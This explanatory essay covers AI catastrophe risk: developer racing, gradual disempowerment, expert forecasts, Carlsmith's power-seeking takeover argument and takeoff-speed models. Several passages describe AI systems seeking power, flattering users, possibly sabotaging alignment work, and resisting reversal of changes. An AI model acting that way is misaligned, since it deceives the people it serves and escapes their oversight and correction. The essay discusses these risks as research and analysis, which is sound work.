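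A race between developers would usually cause harm through one of the other dangers. A hurried developer might release a misaligned model, or protect a model so poorly that terrorists could steal it. People who put competition first think it explains why developers would fail to fix problems they already know about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed and depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. If he is right, competitive pressure that narrows those choices is itself a danger.

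### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, in case automated AI research moves too fast to control, but they did not request a pause itself.

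The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race, but it doesn't show that they fear competition more than misaligned AI. The Decoder reported that the signatories disagree among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gao seems to see coordination as the way to prevent a loss of control over AI, whatever form that loss takes.

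Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explains in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic would not stop alone because a lone developer would fall behind without making the world much safer. This reasoning is very close to that in the table.

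Some companies have slowed down alone, which none would do if the table captured everything that affects their decisions. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. Anthropic went further in November. It adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

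OpenAI's shelved release is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay in training a new model. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold this one back, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control, but it lasted 14 days, far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect that gap from a company willing to slow down a little alone and much more if its rivals must do the same.

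Other pressures still favour speed. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Anthropic itself argues in *2028 AI leadership* that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. That position is compatible with a verified agreement but is also a reason to keep racing until one exists.

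Critics also question the motives of companies that ask for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve everyone's current position, even if its concern about safety is sincere. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants governments to do more, such as using the US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. In the payoff table, both sides can sincerely want mutual caution and still rush, which suggests that this preparation matters more than further statements of concern.

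### When institutions no longer need people

Even if no developer rushed, people could still lose control later as institutions adopt AI. A government's dependence on its people makes coups difficult. Because the government needs their work, taxes and consent, it also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders care little about them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence is part of what makes institutions serve human interests, alongside deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. AI could weaken both the dependence and the controls by replacing human labour and thought.

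Suppose a country's companies replace most of their staff with AI over twenty years. Every AI system follows its instructions, and nobody plans a coup. Each company has little choice, because keeping its human staff would leave it with higher costs than its competitors. Income tax receipts fall, and the government comes to rely on taxes from a few companies with large data centres. When those companies want land and electricity that towns also need, ministers have a strong reason to agree. Citizens can still vote and protest, but a strike no longer stops production, and automated police won't refuse to break up a crowd.

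Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their people. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The effect isn't inevitable. Norway has a great deal of oil and is a democracy, though it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

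The harm would depend on what people lose. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, where they may struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be comfortable for a long time, but people with a very small share of power would have little protection if AI-run companies began to compete with them for energy or farmland.

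Kulveit and colleagues think two safeguards could fail together: the state's ability to correct an economy that is failing people, and the public's ability to correct the state. Companies can turn economic power into political influence, and AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters want. In the past, a culture that left its people unable to work or raise children would have lost out to others. If AI did all the work, a society could adopt such a culture and still grow richer.

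### Three other slow routes to catastrophe

Christiano's first scenario in *What failure looks like* suggests why people might not notice they were losing control. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can test many messages to find which one persuades a voter, but no quick test can show whether it helped the voter choose wisely. Competition would favour systems that were good at measurable goals. Investors might see their wealth grow on paper while their advisers manipulated them into believing the money was having an effect on the world.

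People would correct the worst of these problems until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning. AI systems would then take over the job, but they would also be pursuing measurable goals. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether anything had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, he assumes that researchers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want. Misalignment is therefore part of his scenario, and competition explains why people keep using the systems anyway.

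In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2035, deepfakes and mass surveillance have destroyed trust, automated trading has made markets unstable, and household devices have given hackers new ways to attack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.

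This hypothesis connects the harms that most AI researchers worry about, such as misinformation, to the existential risks that worry safety researchers. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on those harms also reduces existential risk. But the scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and depressions, so the claim that this collapse would be permanent needs a separate argument. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet knows which signs would warn that society is near a critical threshold.

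Gillian Hadfield, the interviewee who feared that unreliable AI would destroy trust in banks and courts, said one reason recovery might be hard is that nobody has a reliable way to create trust where it is missing. She thought people might end up staying at home and growing their own food because dealing with anyone else felt unsafe. She compared this with poor countries where it is hard to get a loan to start a business because banks don't expect to be repaid.

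Hadfield's scenario requires institutions to adopt unreliable AI so widely that customers have no alternative. Normally, a bank whose AI kept breaking the rules would lose customers to a more careful bank. But people can also lose trust in a system that works. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička similarly argues that if enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail.

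### Would aligned AI warn people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes from 2025, argues that the most convincing versions of the theory turn into either misalignment or a concentration of human power. If AI does all the work, people will stop earning wages, but the income will go to the humans who own the companies and data centres. Governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves.

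Aligned AI would also give its owners excellent advice. It could warn a president or chief executive that they were on course to lose control, and they would have every reason to listen. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that host them. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who cheats, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

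This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but even if it is right, most people still could. If elites gained power by letting markets take their course, there might be no secret loyalties or illegal orders for safeguards against coups to stop. Preventing such a concentration of power might depend more on who owns AI and how governments tax it.

Good advice may also fail to change what people do. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, but governments have done less than their own targets require. Many AI systems will work for organisations, so a company's system might warn the company about threats to its profits without considering how earning those profits harms everyone else.

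The critical notes also contain a sympathetic version of the theory, in which about twenty AI companies in several competing blocs sell systems that flatter their users. Customers come to prefer systems that play down long-term dangers. People who insist on honest systems start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version depends on AI being slightly misaligned but not seeking power. According to the notes, this state might not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and would probably either solve the problem or sabotage the work.

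### Could people take control back?

A slow process gives people time to react, and the same notes suggest leaving much of the work until the problems are easier to see. This would be sensible if people kept the power to act on what they learned, but Christiano doubted that they would. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems would be doing almost everything and would not want the changes reversed.

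Jedlička thinks that scenarios of gradual decline leave out organised resistance. He points out that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but none that slows it down. Past societies have argued over new technologies, formed movements against them and changed how people used them. Countries might also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden shifts, and thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

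Resistance would not necessarily make the transition safe. Jedlička warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Many successful past movements also depended on people's power to strike or refuse orders, which AI would take away. People would have much more power to resist while their work still mattered, but the harm would be harder to see at that stage.

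## How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Groups of researchers have given median estimates from about 3% to 30% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while superforecasters put human extinction from AI below 1%. Individuals within each group disagree far more than the medians suggest. The estimates differ partly because the questions covered different outcomes and deadlines, and partly because small differences at each step of a long argument multiply into large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these numbers has a sound enough basis to guide policy.

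### The main estimates

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about the dangers of nuclear weapons, biology and AI, along with dozens of shorter-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but at the end the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

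The tournament's extinction figures in the table come from Grace and colleagues, and its figures for a lesser catastrophe come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The last row comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a newer project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. LEAP's results appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran the 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk.

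| Group | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers (Clarke's survey) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including war and misuse | None | 10% |
| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger's survey) | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | None | 30% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
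| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers at large (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None in most versions | 5%, or 10% on one version |
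| Leaders in existential risk work (Summit) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Which estimates can be compared?

The tournament rows are the safest to compare, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. But the samples were small. For extinction, the 95% interval around the median ran from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. LEAP's question used the same threshold as the tournament's question about a lesser catastrophe, more than 10% of people dying within five years, so those rows are roughly comparable too. LEAP's experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress, slightly less than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts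 gave without that assumption. But LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried.

The LEAP and Summit rows measure different things. LEAP counts deaths, so it would exclude a takeover that left nearly everyone alive but include a pandemic from which humanity recovered. The Summit question counts permanent disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. The Summit question also didn't mention AI, so the answers include nuclear war and every other danger, although the attendees were probably thinking mainly of AI.

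The 2020 and 2021 surveys seem to contradict each other. In 2020, Clarke and his colleagues asked about every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In 2021, Bensinger asked only about AI systems that fail to do what people intend. That narrower risk can't be more likely than the total, but the answer was three times as high. The wording of the outcome also differed, and "drastically less" value than the future could have had may sound easier to reach than "existential catastrophe". The respondents differed too. Among those who named an employer, MIRI staff made up about a fifth in 2021 but only one of 43 in 2020. The MIRI staff in the 2021 survey gave a median of 70%.

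Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of 272 specialists reported much higher probabilities, but it set a far lower bar for a catastrophe than the tournament, which required about 800 million deaths. Under current practices, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's estimates for 2030 were correspondingly lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%. They also caution that the 18 figures do not imply that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because a single event could involve several of the risks.

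Medians also hide most of the disagreement. At the Summit the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more, and the lowest answer was 5%. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

Optimists can also give high estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to do every task better than people was more likely to turn out well than badly. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Across all respondents, the median estimate for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

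### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys the same people every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

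Many earlier surveys paid people the same amount regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. LEAP rewards accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. To be scored, each question has to specify in advance what would count as a yes. The rewards are a good incentive for questions that will resolve within a few years, but they do little for a question about 2100, because few panellists will live long enough to receive them.

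People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited but 28% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to match their share of those invited, the results barely changed. But the surveys they checked covered subjects such as electricity use and drug discovery, and ties to effective altruism might matter more for a question about mass death.

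LEAP asked about catastrophe in its ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panellists considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

| By | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
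|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow into a catastrophe, and some expected warnings to prompt protective laws first.

The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. In 2025, experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the moderate scenario carries a risk between 2% and 10%, the combined risk for 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and answers from two different years. The scenario question was also odd because it asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would describe progress in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error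 in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this question.

Some evidence suggests that the panel has underestimated progress. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anyone who concludes that the rapid scenario is now more likely has reason to move towards the higher figures.

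LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that AI is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, so a war or pandemic without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the older dangers were serious enough without AI.

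#### Smaller disasters and authoritarian rule

The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. In the tournament, by contrast, superforecasters were less worried than the experts. The difference suggests that superforecasters mainly doubt that harm from AI would reach an unprecedented scale.

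Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. This ranking doesn't show which danger is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, roughly 16 million times the 50 that count here. A faulty power grid could plausibly kill 50 people, but not 800 million.

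One forecast is relevant to the fear of AI-enabled human takeover. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The question does not cover whether such governments would last, so these are not estimates of an existential catastrophe.

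### How small disagreements become large ones

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, broke the case for misaligned takeover into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

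| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
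| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth steps. On the third, he expected developers to find it hard to control a system's goals, but thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth, he compared a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Damage on that scale would be terrible, but it is very far from the end of human control and might frighten governments into acting.

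The result is sensitive to the estimate for each step. If the first step rises from 65% to 95% and the third from 40% to 55%, the product doubles to about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He first published the argument in April 2021, and by May 2022 he put the overall risk above 10%.

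The same arithmetic can turn moderate disagreements about each step into a large disagreement about the total. Someone who gives each of six steps 70% gets 12%, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 1.6%. That sevenfold gap is close to the one between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction. At 90% a step the result is 53%, and at 30% it is 0.07%, more than 700 times lower. In 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad estimated the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%. Someone could reach that figure by giving each of six steps about 8%, without calling any of them impossible.

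#### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Critics object that a chain of steps covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound. An AI system might seek power without meeting his definition, or somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But his estimate leaves out people who use AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. If three other routes each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 19% instead of 5%.

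Another problem is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get an overall probability above about 53% with six steps or 28% with twelve. People may also estimate later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems have just done a trillion dollars of damage, the safeguards have already failed badly, which should make the next step more likely.

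Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he acknowledges, because he already had the six-step version in mind. He also notes that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Counting the steps therefore doesn't show whether an estimate is too low. A critic has to identify a route to catastrophe that the argument omits or argue that a particular step should have a higher probability.

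Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages make the risk look larger than it probably is. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of six steps needed for a catastrophe is either 90% or 30% likely, and considers the two equally plausible. The average for each step is 60%, which gives an overall risk of 4.7%. But if three steps turn out high and three low, the risk is only 2%, and it is 2% or less in about two-thirds of the combinations. A few combinations with much higher risk pull the average up. Using a similar model, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% and finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

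This is a useful description of the uncertainty, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A government deciding what to spend on safety doesn't know which combination is the real one, so it has to take the dangerous ones into account, as the average does.

### Do these probabilities have a sound basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to assigning any probability to an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call the practice "pseudo-quantification", meaning that it makes speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a theory that predicts how a society would respond to one, so a forecaster has only personal judgment, and expressing it as a percentage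 does not make it better informed.

Superforecasters' good records are only limited evidence that their forecasts of human extinction are accurate. They earned those records mainly on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Anyone can check whether the events they called 75% likely happened about three times in four. No one can check a one-in-a-thousand forecast of extinction this way, because that would take thousands of similar events and extinction can happen only once.

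Defenders of probabilities reply that vague words are no more reliable than numbers and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities show over time who predicts AI progress well, and can complement other tools such as scenario planning. Ezra Karger, who helped run both the tournament and LEAP, compares these probabilities to the forecasts of inflation and growth that economists have collected since the 1960s. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that tracking the probabilities would show how beliefs about the risks change.

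The comparison with inflation is only partly convincing, because economists soon learn whether their forecasts were right. LEAP tries to address this by also asking about the near future. Its median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the actual figure will be known long before 2100. A panellist who gets many such questions badly wrong deserves less trust on the larger ones. But someone could forecast cybercrime losses well and still have no special insight into extinction. Narayanan co-authored the paper that introduced LEAP, but this is consistent with his objection because that paper dealt with measurable outcomes.

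Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and wanted governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against anyone who puts 5% into a cost-benefit calculation and treats the result as precise. It is weaker against Carlsmith's use of his figures, because he said people should hold them "very lightly" and offered them partly to make disagreement more productive. For example, two advisers who put the total risk at 1% and 20% may find that they differ mostly on whether governments would act after a first trillion-dollar disaster. They can then study how governments responded to past disasters,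 even if neither total deserves much trust.

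## What would make takeoff fast or slow?

Takeoff would be fast if AI did AI research and each improvement sped up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the work slowed it. It would be slower if research had to wait for computing power, people or factories. In 2026, AI did a rapidly growing share of the research at leading companies, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and AI agents did badly when Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, asked them to invent a training method. Nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether progress would keep accelerating.

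### When does progress feed on itself?

Economists who study innovation use an equation that also works as a simple model of AI research:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, such as how much a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. R is research effort, and k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, but λ may well be lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software quality doubles, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

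When people do the research, steady growth requires more and more researchers. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a company would have to quadruple its research effort each time its software doubled in quality, or the software would improve at a slower rate.

AI could remove the need to keep hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So if AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ exceeds β.

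Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the second doubling takes 0.71 years, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 3.4 years, so the equation gives runaway growth within that period. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

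| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |

Growth can speed up and still be slow. If λ − β were only 0.1, a thousandfold improvement would take about seven and a half years, not much less than with steady growth.

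Growth that slows down can also start very quickly. Suppose a company automates its research and suddenly has a hundred times as much research effort. With λ at 0.5, progress becomes ten times faster. If β is 1, each doubling still takes longer than the last, but the thousandfold improvement in the bottom row now takes seven and a half years instead of 75. A slow takeoff therefore requires both a low λ − β and either a modest initial jump or something outside the equation that holds progress back.

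### Experiments need computing power

AI systems doing research could propose thousands of new training methods in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires training models. If the number of chips stays fixed, these systems will have to wait for their experiments to finish.

The equation can include this limit. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of L × C, where L is the labour of AI researchers and C is the computing power for experiments. If L rises with A but C stays the same, R rises only with the square root of A, which halves the effect of λ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, this turns runaway growth into steady growth. If experiments and thinking cannot replace each other at all, adding AI researchers soon stops increasing R.

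Those who expect a fast takeoff can reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. A test that once needed a thousand chips might need only a hundred, and better researchers might choose more informative tests. How much this helps depends on whether results from small experiments hold at full scale. Some methods work in a small model but fail in a large one, so companies may still have to use many chips to run tests near full scale.

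OpenAI expects both labour and computing power to matter. Its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Tasks left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people must do 10 days of the work at their usual speed. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. No matter how fast the AI is, the project takes at least 10 days, so it can speed up at most tenfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

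A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. The limit also holds only while people keep that tenth of the work. If AI takes over nine-tenths of what remains, the maximum rises to a hundredfold. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will quickly take over the last human tasks or struggle for many years with some of them, such as choosing a research direction.

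The same reasoning makes some popular measures of AI's contribution hard to interpret, because ten times as much code can mean much less than ten times as much progress. Kwa wrote a post about what a rise in the amount of code at Anthropic implies about research speed. One reader explained that if researchers spend half their time on other work, and each project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. A bigger rise would suggest that they are using code in place of something else, for example by building and testing ideas they would once have rejected after some thought. Another reader described this at their own company, where people test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

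### Physical limits and the wider economy

The equation sets no limit on software improvement, but there is one, because a fixed set of chips can do only so many calculations a second. Nobody knows how far today's software is from that limit. The process in the top row of the table runs for more than three years if a thousandfold improvement is possible, but stops after 1.7 years if only a fourfold improvement is possible. Further progress would then depend on better chips and more of them, and companies take years to build chip factories and power stations.

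A fast takeoff inside a laboratory could also have slow effects outside it, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the wider economy will take decades to adopt AI. For instance, an AI system might design a promising drug in a day, but doctors would still need years to find out whether it helps patients live longer.

The strength of this brake depends partly on how AI learns. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) identifies two important properties: sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and how far the system depends on trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. An automated AI researcher that learned from a few examples and could practise in accurate simulations might soon be good at engineering or military planning too. If it needed large amounts of data from every new field, major effects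 outside AI companies would lag behind automation within them, which could give governments time to act.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that a sudden advance in a laboratory would transform the whole economy within months. It is less reassuring about takeover or a coup, which might not depend on wide adoption. Toner and colleagues also warn that companies might speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the companies.

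### Continuous takeoff

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to jump ahead suddenly. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the best-known reply, argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it. Christiano expected this earlier system to be valuable already, so companies would use it and compete to improve it. By the time the excellent system appeared, the world would already have changed a great deal, and the new system would be only slightly ahead of its rivals.

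Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic change in history. It would also begin earlier than a sudden takeoff, because weaker systems would already be having large effects.

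Supporters of a sudden takeoff often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have built cities and reached the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a small change could bring a huge gain in that ability. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build useful systems at every stage, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

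This argument is strong if many companies are already working on roughly the right approach, but weaker if almost nobody is pursuing the decisive idea, as Byrnes expects. An early version of a new algorithm might be worse than existing products at everything, attract little investment, and then improve very rapidly once someone got it working. Laws and slow adoption might also keep weaker systems from affecting the economy much, so changes in world output would give little warning of takeoff.

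Continuous progress can still be fast. In the top row of the table, every improvement follows smoothly from the one before, but within three years the doublings take only weeks. If Christiano is right, one project is less likely to surprise everyone overnight, but governments may still not have enough time to respond.

### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. The model includes growing investment, better chips and software, and the gradual automation of research. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that takeoff would take less than one. The transition is continuous in this model, as Christiano expects, but it would give people much less time than many of them would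 want.

Davidson and Houlden later studied software progress alone in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio of λ to β, with a middle value of 1.2, just above the threshold of 1 past which growth speeds up. They estimated a 60% chance that AI that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

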